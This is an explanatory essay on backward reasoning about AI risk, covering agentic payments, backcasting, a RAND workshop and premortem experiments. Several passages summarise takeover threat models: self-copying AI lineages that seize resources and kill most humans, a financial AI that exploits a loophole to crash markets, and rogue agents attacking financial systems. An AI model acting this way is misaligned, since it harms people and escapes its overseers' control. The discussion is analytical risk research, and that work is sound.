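# Reasoning Backward from Worlds Where AI Deployment Goes Acceptably Well

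## What it means to reason backward from a good outcome

Backward reasoning about risk means starting from an outcome, supposed or observed, and working out what had to happen to bring it about. In most work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an analyst reasons forward from a hazard, such as a model that helps criminals break into computers, to the damage it could cause. An analyst reasoning backward starts with a world where AI is used almost everywhere and no catastrophe has happened, and looks for the reasons.

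Payments are one example. The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026) describes payment processes that are planned, started and steered by AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with little human direction. When an agent has little autonomy, the customer fixes the amount and the means of payment, and the agent only triggers the transfer. A highly autonomous agent chooses the time, means and route, within a mandate the customer granted in advance. The Bundesbank expects limits such as maximum amounts to constrain agents in practice, much as a mandate constrains a direct debit, and notes that agentic payments still have a small share of the market. Suppose, though, that one country's banks open nearly all their accounts to agents over the next few years.

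Financial authorities have already described several ways AI deployment could go wrong. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in Milan in November 2026 that large banks already encounter agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank cannot verify the agent or the customer's consent. He gave no count of incidents, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Barr also described a faster kind of bank run. Until now depositors have had to order each transfer, but an agent could notice a better rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. If many depositors used similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could raise cash or a supervisor could step in. Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, told regulators that with such agents the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank could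 have taken seconds instead of hours, according to Banking Dive. Barr also warned of attackers and rogue agents that exploit weaknesses in financial systems, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported.

Suppose that it is 2036, that agents have moved most of the country's money for years, and that nothing terrible has happened. One possible reason is that banks followed the guidance that the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, completed in October 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the guidance asks firms to define when an agent must get a person's approval, with closer oversight for riskier uses. Another is that banks came to demand explicit consent for each action, as Barr called for. The reason may also be something that nobody designed. In *AI agent bank runs possible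 but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) names technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to any agent sweeping deposits out of banks soon.

Depositors' inertia may do a good deal to protect against bank runs, and agents that act for depositors would erode it. A list of hazards will not include inertia because it is not a hazard, and no agency is responsible for maintaining it. An analyst who began with Barr's bank run could also have identified inertia by asking what slows a run today, so the two directions of reasoning overlap, though they differ in what the analyst looks at first.

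### Two directions, three methods

Forward threat modeling starts from a hazard, an actor or a capability and traces how it could lead to harm. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), follows this order. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses specific risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control under those headings. It then covers safeguards, with societal resilience last. An analyst reasoning backward would consider resilience near the start, as one possible explanation of why the harms stayed small.

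A protective process is anything that lowers the chance or severity of catastrophe, such as adaptation, defense or coordination. The protection can be unintentional, so depositor inertia qualifies. To show that a process is protective, the analyst has to argue that catastrophe would have been more likely, or worse, without it. Its presence in a good world is not enough, just as the fact that every bank in the quiet 2036 still publishes an annual report would not show that annual reports prevented a run.

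Three methods of backward reasoning recur in the literature. A success story is a concrete narrative, written in advance, of how an acceptable outcome comes about. It is similar to backcasting, in which planners choose a desired future and work backward to find the steps that lead there from the present. In a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and explains why. A retrospective counterfactual is a claim about how a past outcome would have differed had one factor been absent. The methods differ in whether the analyst supposes the outcome or has observed it, and in whether the outcome is good or bad.

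| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed | Success story; preparade (a premortem with success in place of failure) | Premortem |
| Observed | Retrospective counterfactual about a disaster that did not occur | Retrospective counterfactual about a disaster that did |

The premortem deals in failure, as forward threat modeling does, but it belongs with the other methods because it starts from an outcome and works back to the causes. A threat modeler at the payments authority starts with a known danger, such as a forged agent, and traces whether it would break anything. In a premortem, the authority's staff assume that something has already broken and explain why. One of them might write that the agents asked for human approval so often that clerks stopped reading the requests. In that account, a safeguard failed because it was overloaded, without any attacker or faulty model.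 The exercise is therefore relevant to good outcomes too, because it draws attention to conditions on which success may depend, in this case clerks having time to read.

### What counts as acceptable

An acceptable outcome is one in which AI is widely deployed, no catastrophe follows, and people can still correct the harms that do occur. Without the first condition, a country that banned payment agents would qualify, even though we would learn nothing from its success about how to live with them. The second condition depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) observes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that researchers usually separate existential risks from social ones by the scope of the harm and by whether people can recover from it. The same two measures can define catastrophe more broadly, as harm on the scale of a society or larger that the society cannot undo. This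 includes human extinction, but also mass death, even if the economy recovers, because the deaths are irreversible.

The third condition matters most in a decade without disaster. Suppose the payment agents perform well until 2036, but by then two foreign suppliers run every agent and no bank keeps the staff or software to move money without them. No run has occurred and customers are content, but if the suppliers impose harsh terms or the agents begin to favour certain merchants, the country cannot do anything about it. That outcome is unacceptable even though the decade was calm. A legal power to switch the agents off would not make it acceptable, because using that power would leave people with no way to pay.

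Europe experienced a mild version of this problem in 2026. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that a US export-control directive in June led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access, abruptly cutting Europe off. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, access to one model returned within weeks, while the other stayed limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. The harm was partly reversible, but Europeans could not reverse it themselves. The definition therefore has to specify who can correct a harm, most sensibly the people who bear it or institutions that answer to them.

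An acceptable outcome can include large but recoverable harm. Suppose that in 2031 thousands of similar agents empty a mid-sized bank in eleven minutes. The government guarantees the deposits at a cost of billions, some firms miss their payrolls, and regulators afterwards impose a delay on large transfers by agents. This is a serious policy failure, but the overall outcome can still be acceptable. Requiring a decade without serious harm would set a standard that hardly any major technology has met and would leave very few cases to learn from, though some readers will still find "acceptable" too generous. A recoverable disaster can also help explain a good outcome, if the 2031 delay rule prevented something worse in 2034.

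The definition covers only the outcome, not how it came about, so a decade that went well by luck still meets it. But luck weakens the inference from the outcome to its causes. A payment system with an independent 2% chance of catastrophe each year has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of surviving ten years, even if no protective process improves. Ten years of survival also doesn't narrow down the annual risk much, since a system with a 26% annual risk would still survive that long about one time in twenty. Observers of a calm 2036 could therefore credit approval rules that had done nothing. To tell whether the rules helped, they would need other evidence, such as attacks that the rules visibly stopped, or a neighbouring country that suffered because it lacked them.

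### How long the good outcome has to last

Each of these verdicts depends on how long a period the test covers. The payment system with the 2% annual risk has an 82% chance of passing a ten-year test but only about a 20% chance of passing an eighty-year test. The annual risk may also fall as institutions learn, or rise as the systems grow stronger and people give up the means of control.

The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues for judging outcomes over a long horizon. Its scenario is optimistic in most respects. The first superintelligent systems, which outperform humans at nearly everything, turn out somewhat benevolent. Experiments on weaker systems give useful warning of how stronger ones behave, and defensive technology catches AI systems that try to grow explosively. The scenario lacks a full solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems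 reliably pursue what people want. The essay still guesses that most biological humans die, or die out, some 10 to 80 years later.

The mechanism is selection among digital minds that can copy and modify themselves and are not all governed by a single authority. If even one lineage tries to seize as many resources as possible, its descendants inherit the tendency and come to hold more than less aggressive lineages. This may do little damage while the solar system has unused resources. Once those run out, others will want what slower and weaker beings such as humans have. A coalition of benevolent systems could prevent this by building permanent safeguards, but it would have to act while still dominant, and at machine speed a one-year delay might span many generations.

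An observer who checked this world after ten years might call it acceptable, since AI would be everywhere, humans would be alive and the defenses would be working. That verdict could still be wrong even if the third condition held, because people might be able to correct harms at that date and lose the ability later. The scenario rests on a chain of conjectures about competition among minds that do not exist, and the essay's author expresses a great deal of uncertainty and considers even the optimistic starting assumptions very unrealistic.

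A commenter on the essay defends "muddling through". The commenter argues that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen their use in mills, ships and trains, but not all the consequences, and that planning for a future nobody can foresee may make the task harder. This counts against detailed plans for the year 2100, but it counts less against asking about 2100, since a review of steam power after ten years would also have missed what burning coal did to the climate. The disagreement is about whether a society that can correct its mistakes now will tend to keep that ability, or whether fast competition will remove it unless someone secures it early.

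Very short horizons are also misleading, because low exposure can look like protection. Lagarde said that only 5% of asset managers surveyed this year had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, The Brussels Times reported. If markets stay calm in 2026, their defenses against such systems will have hardly been tested. A useful verdict therefore specifies a date and a level of deployment. For example, it might call an outcome acceptable through 2036, with agents moving most of the money and a working alternative still in place at the end.

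### Pathways that need no AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work. A non-AGI pathway is a causal route to catastrophe in which no step requires such a system. A pathway still qualifies if an AGI happens to carry out a step that a narrower program could also have carried out.

People easily confuse this idea with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms erode a society's resilience until it fails. Kasirzadeh contrasts this slow route with a sudden, decisive event, which writers commonly attribute to AGI or something stronger. She also notes that her argument holds for narrower systems with extreme capabilities in one domain, so how fast a catastrophe unfolds and how general the AI is can vary separately. Automated attacks that wrecked payments, power and water in the same week could require great skill at hacking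 but not much else, so a sudden catastrophe may not need AGI. Some slow catastrophes may still require it, as the decades of competition among superintelligent minds do.

People now disagree about where AGI begins. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Test results do not settle the dispute. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% through the organisers' standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that specialists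 in Australia disputed OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era".

Others set the threshold for AGI slightly higher. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts a system as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter on public works projects and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and has named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive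 by 2028*.

For some pathways, the dispute over AGI makes no difference. A bank run caused by AI agents moving deposits requires only software that can compare interest rates and send a transfer, and nobody in the dispute would call that AGI. The hard cases involve long, varied work with little supervision. If a route to catastrophe requires agents to manage banks for years, handling staff, courts and crises, Huang and Hassabis could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree on whether those models would suffice. The classification then has to rest on the specific abilities each step requires.

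## Success stories and backcasting

The writer of a success story about AI starts from a good outcome and needs a way to work backward to the present. Energy planners already had a method for this. Most energy forecasts in the 1970s extended past trends, and they projected such steep growth in demand that many new power plants seemed unavoidable. The energy analyst Amory Lovins argued that future demand depended mainly on policies that governments could still choose, so planners should describe a desirable energy system and ask which policies would lead to it. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, credit the Canadian researcher John Robinson with turning Lovins's idea into a step-by-step method and naming it backcasting. In Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982), the analyst sets policy goals and then determines how to meet them. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson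 proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years and applied it to national problems of environment and development.

### How a backcast works

Robinson's procedure has six steps. The analyst first decides what the exercise is for, then turns the desired future into specific goals, constraints and targets. Next, the analyst describes the present system and lists the exogenous variables, which are conditions the planners do not control, such as population growth or world fuel prices. Finally, the analyst builds scenarios that connect the present to the target and works out their consequences. If a scenario proves physically impossible or has intolerable side effects, the analyst revises it and tries again.

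Damsø and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the Danish region of Zealand. In their end state, the region's 17 municipalities would run entirely on renewable energy from within its borders in 2050. Energy demand was 96 petajoules in 2008, and they projected that it would reach 187 by 2050 if nobody restrained it. The region's own renewable sources could supply about 129. The region could therefore reach the end state only by cutting projected demand by at least 58 petajoules, or nearly a third, and energy losses in conversion made the required cut larger. They estimated that savings and efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75 petajoules, which would leave room for those losses.

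A forecaster could have produced the figure of 187. The backcast also set a deadline for closing the gap between 187 and 129. But the region had no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to act on the plan.

When the end state is far off, planners can work back in stages. The futurist Andy Hines describes a project that started from scenarios for 2090 and derived a version of each for 2060, then for 2035. The team also forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility. Forecasting forward can show that a step that looked necessary when working backward doesn't lead anywhere.

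The same procedure works for the country whose AI agents move most of its money by 2036. Suppose its payments authority wants people to be able to pay without agents in that year. Some bank staff would have to know how to run the older system, and they would need practice. The authority would therefore have to start regular drills by, say, 2033 and secure funding for them by 2031. Before that, the banks would have to avoid dismissing the last people who could teach the others, so the step to take now is to count those people.

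### Forecasts and scenarios

Forecasters use the past and present to predict what will happen. Scenario planners more often explore what could happen by varying a few driving forces, such as economic growth or the pace of invention, and following each combination forward to a different future. Mander (2008) calls these scenarios prospective, in contrast to backcasting ones. Backcasting starts with a specified future and derives the route to it.

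Exploratory scenarios and backcasting also serve different purposes. According to Kok (2011), planners often use exploratory scenarios to raise awareness, stimulate creative thinking or learn how social, economic and environmental forces affect one another. They use backcasting to examine paths to more and less desirable futures, including some that nobody wants. Choosing the end state is therefore a value judgment that more data will not settle.

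In practice, planners often use these methods in sequence. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises officials to develop their desired futures with other tools before a backcasting workshop. The workshop then identifies what would help or hinder those futures, and officials use the results to write an action plan. A forecast can also show whether a backcast is worthwhile, since planners have little reason to work back from a target that existing trends already lead to.

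### The RAND workshop

On 12 June 2024, the American research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day workshop at RAND's Washington office to try backcasting on AI. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) contains the proceedings. The organisers deliberately excluded doomsday scenarios and existential risk from AGI. They wanted to know how powerful and widespread AI might lead to a broadly desirable future, and whether knowing history would help people imagine how to get there.

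The twelve participants included senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, executive branch staff, and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to RAND or the institute, for example through an advisory board.

Earlier RAND exercises started from futures that the participants already wanted or had written themselves. One brought together people committed to ending traffic deaths in the United States. The twelve participants in the AI exercise had no shared picture of a good future with AI and no time to create one, so the organisers gave them two scenarios for 2045.

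In Rising Choir, which came from a competition run by the group Existential Hope, power is highly decentralised. An open-source AI tool collects and combines the opinions of billions of people, who use it to decide everything from where to put drinking fountains to international treaties. Humanoid robots, about two per person, do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times larger. In this scenario, AI never became AGI because of "both regulatory and developmental limits".

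RAND staff wrote the other scenario, The Singularis, as a less decentralised counterpart. In it, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them. AI systems allocate resources, everyone receives a basic income, and people work ten hours a week.

Each scenario went to one group of participants. The organisers asked them to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how AI had brought about human flourishing, even though people in 2025 had expected otherwise. Each group had to work out what the key actions were between 2025 and 2030, what happened after that, and which surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each group as the book's author.

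The group discussing The Singularis produced something like a causal pathway. Patients with chronic diseases or disabilities would ask for AI implants and similar treatments, and regulators would approve them. The treatments would gradually move from repairing impairments to giving people new abilities. Participants then asked who would decide which enhancements to allow, and what would happen if an enhancement made someone a better criminal. The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. Its members doubted that a decentralised tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge, or that new technology would raise productivity as much as the scenario required.

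Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute presented three historical case studies on technologies that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then returned to their scenarios and revised their routes.

Lempert and colleagues report that the discussion broadened. One group asked whether twentieth-century institutions would suit a world with new technology and kinds of work, and discussed how people had managed complicated shared problems without a central state. The other group discussed regulation and investment. Its members suspected that large companies had used warnings about existential risk to propose licensing rules that would protect their own position. They also thought governments had few sources of advanced technical advice outside the large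 technology firms.

In the closing session, many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power. They said that if the whole economy came to depend on a few providers of cloud computing or data storage, one provider's failure could spread widely. Some thought governments might eventually have to regulate AI services as essential utilities, like electricity. Participants worried that universities and public laboratories lacked the expertise to help governments regulate well. They also noted that private investors now fund much more research than the government does, and that the search for quick profits has led to booms, busts and neglect of long-term work.

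### What the workshop can show

None of these concerns depends on AGI, so the workshop is relevant to non-AGI pathways. However, the participants were discussing obstacles to a good future and did not trace how any of them could lead to catastrophe.

It is much harder to say that backcasting produced the concerns. The workshop had no control group, and Lempert and colleagues state that they did not formally evaluate how the history affected the discussion. The case studies also covered many of the same points as the participants' conclusions.

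| Concern in the closing session | Reported in the morning? | Case study on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Yes; one group said that large companies monopolise AI tools | Monopolies and trusts |
| Dependence on a few providers | No | Monopolies and trusts, with a question about dominant digital platforms |
| Weak public expertise | Partly; one group thought the government slow to react | None directly |
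| Boom-and-bust investment | No | Technology booms and crashes, with a question about AI bubbles |
| Displaced workers and inequality | Partly; one group stressed retraining | Technologies that displaced workers |

Four of the five concerns match a case study, including both of those that don't appear in the morning's reported discussion. This is roughly what one would expect if the exercise repeated ideas the organisers had supplied. There is somewhat better reason to credit the exercise with the concern about weak public expertise, since none of the questions listed with the case studies is directly about it. Even so, a group that included policy experts and executive branch staff could have raised it at any meeting about AI.

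The morning session can't serve as a comparison without history either, because the organisers had sent everyone a 30-page version of the case studies in advance. Anyone who read it had learned about monopolies and crashes before the workshop opened. By the afternoon, the participants had also spent an hour on their scenario, answered a journalist's questions and got to know one another, and any of this might have broadened the conversation.

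The proceedings were written after the workshop and may mix some of the authors' later thinking with what participants said. The account of the afternoon cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may need less capital than people thought, but DeepSeek became widely known for this in January 2025, seven months after the workshop. The authors may have added the example themselves.

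The concerns may still be right. The organisers presented history because they hoped it would influence the discussion, and a lesson from the age of trusts may well apply to cloud computing. But because the workshop's conclusions matched the lesson presented there, it offers little independent evidence for either the concerns or the method.

Lempert and colleagues suggest surveying participants before and after future workshops and, for comparison, giving only some of them the case studies. One could also give another group equally detailed history on a different subject, such as epidemics or aircraft accidents. If that group talked about early warning and accident investigation instead of monopoly, that would mean the results depend on the choice of history. A further group could use the same material but start from hazards, which would test the value of working backward. Psychologists have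 run controlled experiments on imagined success in simpler settings. A workshop trial would not show whether threat modelers had already identified the same concerns.

### When participants write the ending

Lempert and colleagues also recommended that participants write their own scenarios next time. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) reports on a workshop where participants did this. The workshop was about open AI, in which developers release parts of a system, such as its code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). People from several sectors jointly described desirable futures and the role of AI in them, then worked out actions and a research agenda that might lead to those futures.

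The participants' disagreements became clear when they tried to turn broad aspirations into actions. Some treated openness as a goal, while others valued it only as a means. They disagreed about whether to expand openness or ensure meaningful access, whether openness should be mandatory or conditional, and whether it was enough on its own or worked only with suitable governance and use.

These disputes have practical consequences. A law that requires developers to publish their weights would satisfy someone who sees openness as the goal, but it would do little for a university that cannot afford the computers to run the model. Both might have endorsed the same vision of open AI that serves everyone, because it did not require them to choose between openness and access. Working back from that vision exposed a disagreement that could have split the coalition later.

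The workshop provides limited evidence about what would cause a good outcome. It shows what one group wanted and where its members disagreed, which helps to judge whether they could act together, but not whether their actions would work. People from Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, all of which promote openness, helped write the paper. A workshop with more critics of open release might have disagreed about whether developers should release powerful models at all.

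Smith and colleagues also argue that a small number of powerful actors, especially large technology firms, have too much influence over what openness means and which AI futures people consider. If so, it also matters who chose the scenarios in RAND's exercise. RAND chose two futures, and twelve people, most of whom had ties to the organisers, explained how those futures came about.

### Stories about more powerful AI

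Other writers have used success stories for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022, five researchers sketched six such stories. In one, alignment turns out to be easy. In another, the first transformative system does what its operators intend by luck. A third relies on many overlapping safeguards, so that a model that fools one test fails another. The remaining three involve strict regulation after an accident, cooperation led by the United States and China, and a government project so far ahead of its rivals that it has time to be careful.

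The researchers used these stories, not all of which they found likely, to look for "catalysts", factors that could make a good outcome more probable. Auditing firms, benchmarks and red teams (people who attack a system to expose its faults) appear as catalysts in both the story about overlapping safeguards and the story about an accident. This overlap is more useful than either story, because a government can support a measure that helps in several stories without first deciding which one to believe.

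The accident story also shows why a success story needs a definition of success. In it, a financial firm's AI exploits a loophole and causes a stock market crash. Hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs, humanitarian crises follow in poorer countries, and governments restrict advanced AI, which gives researchers time to solve alignment. This counts as success if the only aim is to keep control of AI. But if the crises kill people on a massive scale, the outcome is not acceptable in the sense used here, because a catastrophe has already occurred.

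A 2023 essay describes a success that depends much more on luck. Its author had previously written success stories in which a leading AI company and a body that sets and monitors standards made many good decisions. This time he asked what would happen if the groups working on catastrophic AI risk hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He still put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%.

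He argues that AI systems at roughly human level might prove easy to align, perhaps with fairly basic measures such as training some models to point out dangers in others. If so, aligned systems could come to far outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems could then help people find security holes, demonstrate the danger to governments or develop better alignment methods before stronger systems arrived. He compares imperfect protection to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

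Critics of this picture argue that AI could become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone could use aligned human-level systems, and that a few misaligned systems, even heavily outnumbered, might do irreversible damage if attack is much easier than defense. The author considers both objections plausible but thinks each is more likely wrong than right. One of his reasons for hope has since weakened. In 2023 developers trained the leading models mostly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. He considered this mix relatively safe but guessed that it would change, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

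The 2022 stories yield a list of things to build, and the 2023 essay gives a reason to build them even when nobody can make the whole list work, since each may improve the odds a little. But the essay guards less against wishful thinking, because a story that relies on luck can remain plausible even if almost any particular measure fails.

### What a fixed ending can hide

One objection to all such stories is that a preset ending discourages surprise. If participants know that 2045 turns out well, they will tend to write each setback as something that people overcame. The RAND organisers tried to counter this by asking for surprises that hindered as well as helped. They also pointed out that fixing the ending usefully limits the number of paths to consider. The possible paths forward from 2025 soon become too numerous for anyone to follow.

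The workshop gives each side some support. The Rising Choir group discussed a political or economic shock that might provoke a backlash and lead to radically decentralised politics. Its members recognised that such changes could end badly, so starting from a fixed utopian ending did not prevent them from seeing another. But the organisers had not asked them to explore that possibility, and the members did not report where it led. A backcasting team could set aside time to take its own story up to 2030 and ask what else might follow, much as Hines's team checked its scenarios by working forward.

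Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely while making it less probable. Suppose a story about payment agents has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. Two more such steps reduce that to about 7%, yet the longer version may be more convincing because it explains more. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts.

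A defender of backcasting can reply that nobody should read the story as a forecast. Even if one route has only a 7% chance, a good outcome could still be likely, since ten mutually exclusive routes with a 7% chance each would give it a 70% chance. This is a fair defense of the method, but readers may still believe the plot. It is safer to present several stories with different plots and point out the conditions they share.

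The objection also complicates the RAND organisers' advice to use more detailed scenarios, though they wanted the detail to rest on data. Detail based on data improves a backcast because critics can check it. The Zealand figures, for example, ruled out a future in which demand kept rising and the region still supplied itself. In The Singularis, an AI-enhanced human called Aidhan meets a friend, Nedd, in a café. This makes the world easier to picture, but no fact about the café could show that the scenario was impossible.

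Stories can also obscure the assumption that their outcome most depends on. In Rising Choir, regulation and technical limits kept AI from becoming AGI, and the scenario covers this in one sentence. Unless the technical limits were enough, someone would have had to write the rules, persuade rival countries to accept them and detect violations. A full account of how this happened might matter more than all the detail about the robots. The published discussion instead covers arguments over the opinion-gathering tool, productivity and population decline.

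A reader of the 2022 stories found a similar gap in the one where alignment is easy. Even if developers could make an AI system do what its operators want, the operators might want something terrible or not know what to do with it. One of the researchers accepted the criticism and said they had left such problems out to keep the piece short.

Robinson's list of exogenous variables is a partial remedy, because planners who write one must state what they take as given. In Zealand, the 129 petajoules of renewable energy depended on farms becoming more productive, which would free land for energy crops while food output stayed the same. Damsø and colleagues stated this assumption, so a reader who doubts it can lower the supply figure and check whether the plan still works. The payments authority could test its 2036 story the same way, by removing one assumption at a time. If agents can still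 move most of the money safely after a drill is cancelled, the drill was probably a minor detail. If everything fails once the two foreign suppliers stop cooperating, the story depended on their goodwill, and the authority should ask why they would cooperate.

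## Experiments on premortems and imagined success

The payments authority can test only the assumptions that its staff have noticed and are willing to mention. A premortem is a way to find the others. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for project teams. Researchers have since tested it in experiments, a few of which compared it with a version where participants imagine success instead of failure.

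### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise that starts once the team knows the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they wouldn't normally mention for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they continue taking turns until the list is complete. Afterwards the manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

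The leader of a premortem asks what did go wrong, rather than what might, so a person who names a flaw is doing what the leader asked. At one large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. In another session, for a project to build software for the military staff who organise air campaigns, someone who had been silent throughout the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

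One person in that session already knew about the laptops, others already knew about the shortcut, and the premortem got them to speak. Klein chose these cases to promote a method he had invented, so they show how a premortem can help but not how often it does.

A preparade has the same steps as a premortem, except that the leader announces a success. The authority's staff might use a premortem to explain an imagined week in 2036 when nobody could pay for food, and a preparade to explain why no such week occurred.

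### More reasons, but not necessarily better ones

Klein supports his method with one piece of research, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington of prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. Klein writes that prospective hindsight increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that this overstates the finding. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons.

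Suppose a clerk can think of ten causes when told that a bank run might happen, and thirteen when told that it has happened. The three extra causes may include the one that matters, or they may just restate that somebody was careless. The count would be the same in both cases. Klein's stronger wording, about correctly identifying reasons, has spread nevertheless. STVP's *The Perks of Imaginary Time Travel*, an advice piece for managers from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, repeats it word for word.

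### Tests against other ways of reviewing a plan

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided the students among five conditions. Some did a premortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons, listed only its cons, or reviewed it in another way. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. Veinott and her colleagues attributed the initial drop to the premortem's focus on failure and its assumption that the failure is certain.

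Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students thought, and the experiment did not measure how well the plan would have worked. The later rise in confidence is ambiguous for the same reason, since the students may have repaired the plan or simply felt better after writing something down.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to measuring quality in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70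 for both creativity and plausibility.

Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and recommended better changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether teams had identified the "black swan" risks that the real planners missed. The premortem teams did better on this too. Gallop (2018) reports in his dissertation on the comparison, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

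This is the best evidence for the method, because the panel could compare the teams' answers with what had actually happened. But it is a single engineering case, and brainstorming may be a weak comparison, since groups that brainstorm together tend to produce fewer distinct ideas than the same number of people working alone. In Klein's procedure people write alone before anyone speaks, so part of the advantage may come from that step rather than from imagining failure.

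A 2017 thesis compared the premortem with a more similar method, in which people described the worst case for a plan. In one experiment with 72 participants, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions people gave. In another, with 82 participants and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. The mix of reasons differed between the methods in both experiments. For someone choosing between forward and backward methods, this is more interesting than the count, since it suggests that using both would produce a wider range of reasons.

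The thesis also included one of the few tests of performance. Fifty-two Army cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with the standard military way of reviewing a plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan.

A team can also identify a problem and then do little about it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members through a year-long project. The teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Many worried about excessive complexity, yet few simplified their designs. Practitioners are more enthusiastic about premortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight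 years of use at the Savannah River Site and strongly endorsed the technique, though the site already credited it with greatly improving its work.

### Imagined failure compared with imagined success

Few experiments directly compare imagining failure with imagining success. *Premortem*, a conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), describes one with 53 students at Michigan Technological University. The students read an email from the university that warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. They rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and both listed reasons for the outcome. A control group did an unrelated task. All the students then rated their confidence again.

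Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the others (p = 0.024), a large difference of 0.81 standard deviations. Only the premortem group differed from the control group. With about 18 students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in confidence from imagining success. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in a group. The poster reports F = 0.85 and p = 0.772 for that comparison. These figures do not match, though neither would indicate a significant difference.

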